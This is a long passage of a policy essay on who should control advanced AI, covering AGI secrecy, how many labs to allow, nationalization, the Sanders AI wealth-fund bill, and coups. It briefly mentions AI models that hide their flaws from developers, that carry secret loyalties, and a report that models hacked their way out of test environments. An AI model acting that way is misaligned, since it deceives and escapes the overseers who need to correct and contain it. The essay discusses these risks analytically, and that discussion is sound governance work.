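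An internal-only model is also much harder for rivals to check, because they can't test it for secret loyalties the way they could test a product they can buy. If two labs both keep their models internal, each still has a strong system of its own and could perhaps resist the other, which is better than a monopoly. But most of the policing that Davidson and Hadshar expected from competitors is only possible if labs release their models.

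Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and doesn't argue for unconditional openness. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete. This would give outsiders strong models and the skill to examine models built by others, but if the commons trained frontier models itself, it would be one more project to secure.

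### The danger of building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks secrecy makes both a power grab and a loss of control more likely. In April 2025 he published the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which he had drafted a year earlier. He guessed that frontier capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about them. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer, fearing a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown, and to use it in the meantime to build something more powerful.

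Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to ignore. Developers can find and fix an AI's flaws over time if those flaws don't affect its willingness to be corrected. But a single flaw that leads the AI to hide the others could be fatal, and Kokotajlo thinks a small, hurried team would probably miss it.

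He expects company leaders to tell the president even if they are plotting to take power. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it and believed that secrecy kept it from China would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president also wouldn't have the technical knowledge to judge the company's safety claims, and each expert he consulted might leak the secret. Secrecy can therefore tie a private lab to the presidency without a merger, while excluding Congress and the public.

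If the AI did turn out to be obedient, Kokotajlo sees the same dangers as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the few people in command might seize power or hold on to it because they fear prosecution.

He once opposed openness because he thought it would cause an intense race that a careless developer might win. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. China would probably find out about advances through spying, so secrecy would mainly keep the American public ignorant, much as the Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument applies better to China than to American rivals, which have no state intelligence service to tell them what another lab has achieved. An announcement could show them that a method works and encourage them to copy it.

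Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which companies publish what their systems can do but not the weights. Once a company's models passed certain tests, it would post its best internal results. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to study every model it still used internally. It would also publish its reasons for thinking the models safe, and let employees criticize those reasons online without approval. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety questions. The same few people would still make the decisions, but others would know enough to object.

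These measures fit much better with several private labs than with the classified project Aschenbrenner wants, which could hardly admit ten thousand outsiders. But the labs have only partly followed Kokotajlo's advice. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 itself, but the public learned of the wider debate about unreleased models from employees who talked to a reporter.

### How many would be enough?

A more basic objection to several projects is that each one might build a catastrophically misaligned AI. A reader compared developing AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some are deadly. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building such a system, the risk that at least one does is about 10% with two projects and about 26% with six. The reader argued that another project's aligned AI might not help much, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them.

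One author replied that a single good lab might save the rest by discovering a reliable way to align AI, or by producing experimental evidence of danger that forced everyone to take precautions. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader thought companies would be reluctant to give such a discovery to competitors. The author admitted that a single project could become preferable once AI was superhuman and could design weapons that could end the world.

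The urn also exaggerates how much the number of projects matters. One lab that trains ten successive systems takes ten risks, so a merger helps only if it also leads to fewer or more careful attempts. Labs that use similar methods could also all make the same mistake, in which case closing some would remove little risk and keeping them would provide little insurance. In Fortune's report, for example, the departing Anthropic researcher said that models from more than one developer had hacked their way out of test environments.

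Having several projects does not prevent coups either. A lab with a lead of a few months might be able to seize power before the others understood what was happening. If the technology favored attackers, having five labs could give five groups the ability to attempt a coup. Another reader asked why anyone would want many independent owners of this technology when nobody wants that for other weapons of mass destruction. The authors agreed that some capabilities should stay restricted, but thought regulation and security might achieve this without reducing the number of labs.

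In the 2025 exchange about racing, someone, apparently Davidson, replied that two projects were probably better than one and probably better than six. The 5% example helps explain why. Going from six projects to two cuts the risk of a deadly draw from about 26% to 10%. Going from two to one cuts it by only another five points and removes the last independent lab. But two chief executives can collude more easily than six, and the second lab is a poor check if the same president can replace the leaders of both.

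## The case against government control and against the Manhattan Project comparison

Davidson and Hadshar object to merging the labs but not to a large government role. Other critics doubt that the state needs to run AI development, or fear what it would do with the power. They also distrust the Manhattan Project comparison, which makes a government takeover look like the natural next step.

### A bomb or a power supply

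Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises but denies that a government project follows from them. He finds it believable that AI spending, computing power and algorithmic efficiency will each grow a hundredfold, that the resulting systems will be able to do every cognitive job, and that armies will need them.

His counterexample is electricity. Every tank and missile depends on it, as do the factories that make them, yet private inventors and companies developed it and private companies still produce most of it. Steel and computing are similar. The government buys all three, often without being the largest customer.

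Tabarrok argues that a state can protect a weapon without owning everything that goes into it. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with plenty of both still can't build one without the right engineers and blueprints. The government can leave the early steps of production open and guard the last few. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of both the supply chain and the demand. Aschenbrenner himself compares AGI secrets to the blueprints of the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, and Tabarrok points out that much of the supply chain for that bomber and submarine is private and open.

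The main disagreement is over how much work remains after a company has trained a model. Tabarrok grants that governments would fight for exclusive control of a single system that could carry out any task on command. But he thinks AGI may be more like "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of production processes that each add their own tools and information. His evidence comes from Aschenbrenner: in 2024 GPT-4 could solve only about 2% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of real programming tasks, while the coding agent Devin solved 14 to 23% by adding software around a model. An army could buy the model from a company and keep the surrounding software, its plans and its data secret.

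Under this arrangement, the companies would keep the model weights and decide what to train, while military officers would command only the military products. Like Aschenbrenner's Boeing comparison, this arrangement does not account for a lab's ability to use its own model, and Tabarrok doesn't discuss what a chief executive might do with that model.

The best replies came from readers in the discussion under *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. One reader worked at a startup where a few engineers had built effective software around an AI model in a few months, so the reader thought this software was unlikely to be the step that China couldn't copy. The hard part, in the reader's view, was making the chips and building a cluster of them that might cost $100 billion, but anyone who stole the finished weights could skip all of that. The reader thought nuclear weapons had such a choke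 point, because enriching uranium is difficult and easy to monitor, but electricity did not.

Events since then support the reader's view. By 2026, labs were withholding models because the models themselves seemed dangerous, even before any military had added secret information to them. No one keeps electricity off the market for that reason. Still, a choke point is a reason to guard the weights, which the state can do without owning them.

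Another reader thought the government could take control without a Manhattan Project. Officials could offer a lab help with network security in return for "a seat at the table when decisions are made", or they could threaten the lab. On this view, Tabarrok could be right that the labs would remain private companies, but officials would still make the final decisions.

A third reader wondered whether officials would act in time. They might have years to bring large stocks of chips under control if the first AI to alarm them could do long, routine jobs but not AI research. If it could do both, the necessary code and hardware might already have spread too far. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that coding agents already have a crucial role in building AI, which suggests that officials won't get those years.

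Davidson and Hadshar answer the claim of inevitability by asking whether a second project could pay for itself. Tabarrok asks whether the state would need to own a project at all. His argument is much stronger against outright ownership than against the contracts, clearances and threats that other writers expect the state to use.

### Talking an emergency into existence

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast helps to bring about what it predicts, because it persuades people to treat AI as a threat to the nation's survival.

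The argument relies on securitization, a theory from international relations. An issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares that it threatens the existence of something people value, and the audience agrees. The audience then accepts measures that it would reject in ordinary politics. The number of deaths doesn't decide what counts as a security matter. Deogin gives the example of a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant, but if a missile from the same country killed five people, the neighbor might respond with an air strike on the launch site.

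The speaker also has to choose what needs protecting. Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis Deogin draws on, studied ten dangers to humanity, including atomic energy, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. In these cases, some people saw a threat to humanity and called for restraint, while others saw a threat to the nation and called for superiority. Sears found that great powers failed to deal with the danger when the focus on the nation won out, as it did in the 1940s over proposals for international control of atomic energy. The focus on humanity had at least partial success with the ozone hole and biological weapons.

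Deogin classifies *Situational Awareness* as firmly national in perspective. It mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Word counts are weak evidence, but Deogin also finds the reasoning circular. Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words, bases his case for a national effort on that dismissal, and then cites national security as a reason not to pause.

Treating AI as an emergency could also make AGI arrive sooner. If the last stage costs as much as Aschenbrenner expects, perhaps only a frightened government would pay for it. Like Davidson and Hadshar, Deogin also doubts that such a government would use its lead to improve safety.

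The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for a government-run AGI project because people who joined it had no power to stop it once their original reason for racing was gone. *Are you really in a race?* tells the story of the physicist Leo Szilárd, who advocated the project because he feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilárd and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking that the United States use the bomb only after Japan had refused to surrender, and that Truman make the decision personally. The United States went ahead with the bombing in August, four years before the Soviet Union first tested a bomb.

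Deogin expects a declared emergency to move AI into the secrecy of the national security establishment, where scientists who worry about safety would lose their influence. The president and the security agencies would gain control and would also judge whether the emergency continued.

Companies can profit from the same language, though. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* similarly describes the Genesis Mission, a federal program that combines Energy Department resources with those of technology firms, as industrial policy with "national security branding". This kind of emergency gives the labs public money and favors without putting officials in charge of them.

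In Aschenbrenner's defense, a forecast can be true even if stating it helps to cause it. A newspaper that warns of a bank's collapse may start the run that causes it, but the depositors still needed to know. If officials in Washington and Beijing would have recognized the military value of superintelligence anyway, silence would only have left everyone else unprepared. One defender of the essay argued that its main statements were empirical claims and that critics who thought them wrong should explain why. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for its makers' motives and found much the same arguments that AI developers use today. The pressure to build superintelligence existed before Aschenbrenner's essay, and Tallarita concludes that someone very probably will build it if it is feasible.

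This defends the forecast's accuracy, but a forecaster is still responsible for the forecast's effects, especially one who also calls the outcome the only sane option. So far the slogan has spread much faster than the measures. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which his department promised that the United States would win "the next Manhattan Project". But the labs are still private, and the executive order of June 2026 only asked them to show their models to the government. In terms of the theory, officials have declared a threat but haven't yet asked for extraordinary measures. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American rhetoric could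 still push China to race.

### Winning the race and losing the republic

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes as given the racers' premises that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage over every other country, and that governments are rational and know this. It argues that a country that races would face three dangers in succession.

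The first danger is war. If an American system could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centers or chip factories before the system was finished. It might hope to keep the attack limited by using cyberweapons or conventional missiles. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it can't keep pace by stealing the research. China might hold off if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be very close, and either side would risk losing if it delayed for safety.

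Another danger is losing control of the system. Rivals could copy gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires an extremely fast jump in ability. Researchers would then have very little time to develop new methods of control, and a mistake would release a system stronger than the world's armies.

If the country survives both dangers, it faces the third at home. A system that can defeat any foreign power would give its controllers the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman say the controllers could be a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, and think a coup by any of them would be far more likely to succeed with such a system. Democracy would depend on the controllers' goodwill. Katzke and Futerman, like Aschenbrenner, want the system to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, but they think a fast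 and secret race might leave no time to work out how. Even if the system were well designed, the public would have had no say in how it was made.

This undercuts the usual reason for wanting the United States to win, which is to save liberal democracy from an authoritarian rival. The argument applies equally to a private lab, so it is a case against anyone having such a system alone.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the war. Officials might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. China or the United States also seems unlikely to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion could frighten a government just as much. Rendall and colleagues also worry that, even without a race, a war could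 start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Katzke and Futerman think countries can escape the trap because each would rather hold back if the other did too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with these payoffs to one country:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The country races | 2 | 1 |

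(The 2 and the 0 appear to be swapped in their printed table, but only this order fits their explanation.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine, about 11%, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give each side enough confidence to hold back.

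However, the result depends heavily on valuing being left behind at 0, which makes it only slightly worse than a race that both sides join. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the loser faces total military defeat. If being left behind counts as −80, a country should hold back only when it is more than 91% confident that its rival will too, which would require very good inspections.

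Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how strongly a state would be tempted to build a superintelligence. In their example, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build one. They use this example to disagree with Sears, who thought that a state concerned with its own survival must also want to remove threats to humanity. They believe an agreement is possible without anyone putting humanity first, because the data centers would be too large to hide. Their case for an agreement would be weaker if smaller or scattered computers were enough to build a superintelligence, which they admit may happen.

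### Thierer on political control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, Adam Thierer argues that officials would misuse even partial control. This objection does not depend on a race or a coup. He counts shareholdings and profit-sharing deals as a "soft" form of nationalization. Two days after his piece appeared, President Trump announced that his administration was exploring stakes in major AI companies, according to Truth on the Market's *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* (2026).

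Thierer first argues that government control would hurt innovation. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that officials would have picked them. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support, and firms would compete for political favor instead of customers. He thinks the United States would also lose its lead over China, because that lead came from private investment and experimentation.

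He also expects the companies to capture their supervisors. The economist Alfred Kahn observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the existing companies, because it relies on them to deliver. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board that set airline routes and fares, and Kahn decided that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board. The officials overseeing a national AI project would depend even more heavily on one or two labs. They would have formal authority but could seldom risk overruling the executives.

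Thierer's last concern is government influence over speech. The government acquired a special stake in U.S. Steel when Nippon Steel bought into the company, and he writes that the Trump administration has used it to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Similar influence over an AI company could affect its models' answers about the president. A single share with special rights would be enough, because the president wouldn't need to own the lab or give it orders if its executives knew what he could block.

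Another of his examples supports both sides of the argument. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. Private ownership didn't protect the broadcasters, because officials controlled the licenses they needed. AI labs need federal contracts, export licenses and power for their data centers, so the government would have many other ways to pressure them even if it were refused a shareholding.

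Thierer would leave control with competing executives and their customers, subject to broad taxes and general regulations. This arguably leaves the executives largely unchecked, because customers can't punish a lab for what it does with a model it never sells, and a general regulation might not give officials the power to stop a particular training run. An OODA Loop article has the same problem. It treats the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning against nationalization and recommends "unfettered experimentation" with light regulation. But the commission also kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, and the article's approach has no equivalent for a model that could be used as a weapon.

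### Who holds the launch codes?

Gibbons, writing in the military affairs magazine War on the Rocks, is equally wary of the nuclear comparison but doesn't want the government to stay out, and she hopes to give it time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. She thinks the comparison is apt in one respect, because in both cases a single person can have too much responsibility. The president is responsible for nuclear weapons, and company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are responsible for releasing AI models that could eventually harm millions of people.

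The Manhattan Project comparison is misleading about how the harm happens. A nuclear launch can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of one person's order. A released model does damage later, when other people use it, for example, to attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon. No government has released a nuclear weapon for the public to use and improve. Planners who copied nuclear command would concentrate on who gives the final order, and could overlook earlier decisions about what to train and who gets access.

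Government control of AGI modeled on nuclear weapons would also copy the president's sole authority to order their use. Gibbons notes that polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with this authority, that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it for a first strike, and that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. Anyone who cites nuclear weapons as proof that the government can handle superintelligence has to explain why the same arrangement should be acceptable for a more versatile weapon.

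Others think the Manhattan Project is a poor historical comparison. An essay in the South China Morning Post contrasts the wartime state, which was the "sovereign owner" of the bomb program, with the Genesis Mission, in which it is "a mere tenant" of the technology companies. As a tenant, the government could lose access to technology that the companies still control. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a large national effort but prefer the Apollo program as a model because it involved the whole of society. Apollo was also a public program under a civilian agency, so Congress and the press could follow it in a way they could not follow the bomb program. But the president appointed the agency's head, and a more open AGI project could still put one person in charge.

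The investment firm a16z takes the opposite side in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, a satire in which a private company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb. The company offers the government only conditional access. It won't permit "all lawful military uses", and it fits each bomb with a switch that disarms it near a population center. It also keeps an arsenal of its own. a16z uses the satire to criticize labs that restrict how the armed forces may use their models, and to argue against private control on the grounds that nobody elected the company.

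Some readers might want to keep a device that stops a president from bombing a city, which weakens the joke. While the company's terms hold, the government and the company must both agree before the government's bombs can be used, so more people share the decision than with real nuclear weapons. The company can use its own arsenal without anyone else's agreement, and voters can't remove its chief executive.

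## The case for public ownership of the AI companies

People on the political left also complain that nobody elected the AI companies, and some conclude that the public should own them. They want ordinary people to have a say in what the companies build and a share of the money it earns, and they put much less weight on beating China.

### Taking the companies without paying

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the state to take full ownership of the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an October 2026 column for the news site Zeteo, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control. He objects to a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators could block a model's release only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman overstates the bill's effect when he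 treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people, because a rule about blocking releases doesn't make smaller harms legal. But he has a point that a company is helping to decide how much danger the public must accept.

Ackerman adds that people outside the labs can't tell whether the warnings they hear are true. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman thinks the public can only guess whether people like Hubinger are building an extinction machine or helping to inflate a financial bubble.

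Many readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, and one told him how much France had paid for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. He replied in November in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, or at most "$20 and bus fare." He sees the takeover as a question of sovereignty and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

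The act is a poor tool for this. It doesn't transfer ownership, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The act is also a national defense law, and Ackerman criticizes the AI industry partly for "embedding itself within the Security State." When he introduces his plan, he doesn't say how to keep the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies from controlling a confiscated lab.

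### Half of every company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has a more detailed plan, which he argues for in his June 2026 op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. His economic argument is that the public should share in the wealth because AI models learned, mostly without permission or payment, from books, songs, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people produced. He also argues on democratic grounds that a handful of billionaires shouldn't decide how AI changes everyone's lives.

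Taxes or nonvoting shares would satisfy the economic argument. Sanders cites Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil revenues, and Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion. Both show that a state can share wealth from a resource, but Alaska's dividend doesn't give residents a say over where companies drill. The democratic argument requires power over decisions, which Sanders also wants. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no," according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

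He introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in new shares, on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, and a founder who had owned 20% would then own 10%. The fund would own half of every class of share, including any with extra votes. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

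Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That comes to about $350 billion. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, so if the fund owned half the shares, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. He acknowledged that many of the companies don't yet make a profit. Voters who expected a check would also have reason to want the companies to grow quickly, which conflicts with his wish to let the public slow AI down.

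A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If the commission acted by majority vote and the courts enforced the limit on removal, four members would have to agree on how to vote the shares.

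With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders, but it could pass nothing if every other shareholder opposed it. In practice, some shareholders don't vote, which would give the commission a majority of the votes cast. Sanders promised the public equal representation on each company's board, but the bill goes further and requires the commission to fill as many seats as its shares allow. At a company where a simple majority elects the directors, it could fill every seat. The new directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it.

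The bill has no provision for keeping the security agencies out. Placing the commission in the Treasury gives it some distance from the Pentagon, and its official goals don't include military strength. But one of its seven members would represent "public safety or national security interests," and any federal agency, including an intelligence agency, could lend it staff. Nothing in the bill would stop a half-public lab from signing a defense contract or the president from using the Defense Production Act on it. The bill also doesn't specify who would hold the model weights or whose instructions to the models would take priority.

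### What an owner can order

Shares in a lab can give their owner a right to part of its profits, a right to vote, or both. Shareholders with votes help choose directors and approve mergers or changes to the company's charter. Owning shares may also bring a board seat, which lets one person vote on the company's strategy and see its confidential plans. The chief executive, whom the board can dismiss, usually has the right to give orders about a training run or a model.

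Suppose a lab has 1,000 shares and pays $20 billion a year in dividends. The state could hold 100 ordinary shares, with or without votes, and receive $2 billion a year. Or it could hold one special share that lets officials veto certain decisions, such as selling the company or releasing a model.

| The state holds | Yearly dividends | What officials could order | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
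| 10% without votes | $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10% with votes | $2 billion | Nothing | A shareholder proposal, if the other owners are closely divided |
| One share with a veto | $20 million | Nothing | Any decision on the list |

If the state's 10% stake carries votes, they matter only when the other owners are closely divided. Suppose the state has 100 of 1,000 votes. If the other owners split 480 to 420 over a new director, the state can join the smaller side and win by 520 to 480. If they split 600 to 300, its votes can't change the result. Shareholders don't usually vote on training runs, so the state's votes could affect the model only through the directors they helped elect.

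Of the three, the veto share earns the least, and it gives officials the most power because they could refuse to approve a release until the executives did them a favor. It is also the only one that can increase the number of people who must agree to a decision. If a certain use of a model needed the state's approval, the chief executive and an official would both have to agree. But officials could not veto a use the lab never asked them to approve, such as an executive secretly using a model inside the company.

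Owning a large share of OpenAI doesn't necessarily bring control of it. Forkast reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft owns about 27% but doesn't have that power. If the foundation's power over the board belongs to a class of shares, Sanders's fund would get half of that class. But if that power comes from somewhere else in the company's rules, the public could own half of OpenAI without choosing any directors.

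Government stakes in companies carry different amounts of influence. Forkast describes the U.S. government's 9.9% stake in Intel, which cost $8.9 billion, as passive and nonvoting. By contrast, the government's special stake in U.S. Steel has helped it keep a plant open. State investors in China often get some decision-making rights with their shares, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

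### The offers of 2026

The White House was considering a much smaller public stake than Sanders wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested the idea to President Trump in early 2025, according to The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock*. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to households. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that OpenAI might donate some of its shares to start such a fund.

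Trump confirmed on June 5 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. He said "pieces could be given to the American public," which would become a partner in the companies. He also said that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics, but he was less specific about control. His plan was voluntary, and he expected to meet the big developers the following week. Five days later, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted him promising the public great wealth. The executives had reportedly not yet received invitations.

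*Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The choice could decide who votes the shares, as well as how people are paid. A fund under a cabinet secretary would let the president direct a single large block of votes. If the shares were spread across millions of accounts, each owner might get a vote, or whoever managed the accounts might cast all the votes.

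By early July, Altman was discussing a plan for OpenAI to give up a 5% stake and for other labs to give up similar amounts. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join. The offer came days after Washington delayed one of OpenAI's models. The Decoder suggests that closer ties to the government could shield the company from regulation as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's gains, and he may have both reasons.

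Anthropic accepted the economic argument, but The Statesman reports that the company was not in talks about a government stake. Anthropic had earlier proposed national wealth funds that would own shares in AI, and Sanders quotes this proposal in support of his plan. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. He also suggested universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments. Taxes would let the public share the profits without giving officials shareholder votes, so Amodei's approach does little to address Sanders's democratic argument.

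Nothing seems to have come of these proposals by December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary. At the end of August, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the White House had published no details as of July. Nobody appears to have announced a deal since then, and it isn't clear whether the talks are continuing. Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Congressional Research Service thinks companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional if it did pass. Calling the transfer a tax could help defend it, because the government doesn't compensate people for taxes.

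### A public owner and the officials of the day

Under public ownership, whichever officials are in office would act for the public. If Congress had passed Sanders's bill in June 2026, Trump would have nominated all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by Republican leaders. The bill requires those leaders to consult the other party's senior committee member for only five of the seven seats, though Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan. One party could hold up to four seats, which is a majority. A voluntary deal of the kind Trump discussed might have even fewer limits. The Decoder points out that such a deal could increase the administration's influence over the industry without a vote in Congress.

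A government that owns part of a lab has a financial interest in the decisions it is supposed to judge. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). If officials delayed a dangerous model and the company's value fell by a tenth, the government would lose $6 billion. With the 50% stake that Sanders wants, it would lose $150 billion. His bill bans the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money, and it would have more reason to if millions of voters depended on the dividends.

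Sanders replies that private owners answer to even fewer people. His office says that "fewer than a dozen" oligarchs now decide the future of AI. The commission would also be small, with seven members, but they would need the Senate's approval, could not own AI shares, and would have to publish their votes every quarter. They could not have worked for an AI company in the previous two years or join one for five years afterward, which would make it harder for the industry to capture them. Voters can also eventually replace the president and senators who choose the commissioners.

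That is a good answer to anyone who thinks private control is more accountable, but a weaker one to the worry that a president is better placed than a chief executive to carry out a coup. The bill's rules on openness also have a gap. They require an annual report on what commissioners do on company boards, but another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards. The commission's representatives would sit there instead, and it isn't clear that they have to report anything.

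The bill would keep the labs separate but give one owner half of each, so they might be less willing to expose one another's misconduct or resist the same officials. Sanders partly guards against this by forbidding the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors. But the ban could stop the commission from making every lab pause at once, even though Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI as a whole. The commission might have to slow one company while the others carried on.

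## Would the checks on presidents and generals still work?

Sanders's commissioners could vote to hold back a model, and a judge could order a president to respect the vote, but neither could enforce the decision alone. Clerks, engineers, police officers and soldiers would have to carry it out and ignore any contrary order. Aschenbrenner and others who trust long-tested American institutions with superintelligence are also relying on these people. Critics agree that the institutions have held so far, but think this is largely because a ruler could do very little without the help of thousands of people. They expect AI to replace that help.

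### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictator needs censors, propagandists, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, and any of them might steal, leak or conspire. Gunitsky (2026) adds in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that talent makes the problem worse, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyal people over able ones, and have governed badly as a result.

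Even people who already command soldiers often fail to get enough cooperation to seize power. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, lists 457 illegal and open attempts by military officers or other members of the state elite to unseat a country's leader. Just under half (227) succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days. The count leaves out plots that collapsed before anyone acted, so the failure rate for all plots must be higher.

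Naunihal Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014) and concluded that officers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they fear a war inside the army. Plotters therefore hurry to the radio station, since a coup usually succeeds if they can convince everyone that it already has. Plotters with an obedient automated force would have much less need to convince anyone.

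South Korea came close to losing its democracy on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he hadn't carried out the order. The 190 lawmakers who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The constitution gave the lawmakers the right to hold that vote, but they were able to hold it only because the soldiers hesitated.

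A single refusal seldom stops a ruler who can replace the person who refused. He has to run out of willing replacements first. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and the army entered the city without him.

Ordinary citizens can make soldiers more likely to refuse orders. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. This doesn't prove that nonviolence caused the difference, since people may choose peaceful protest where a government is already weak. But one of the book's explanations is that large peaceful crowds win over members of the security forces, some of whom have relatives among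 the protesters, which robots would not.

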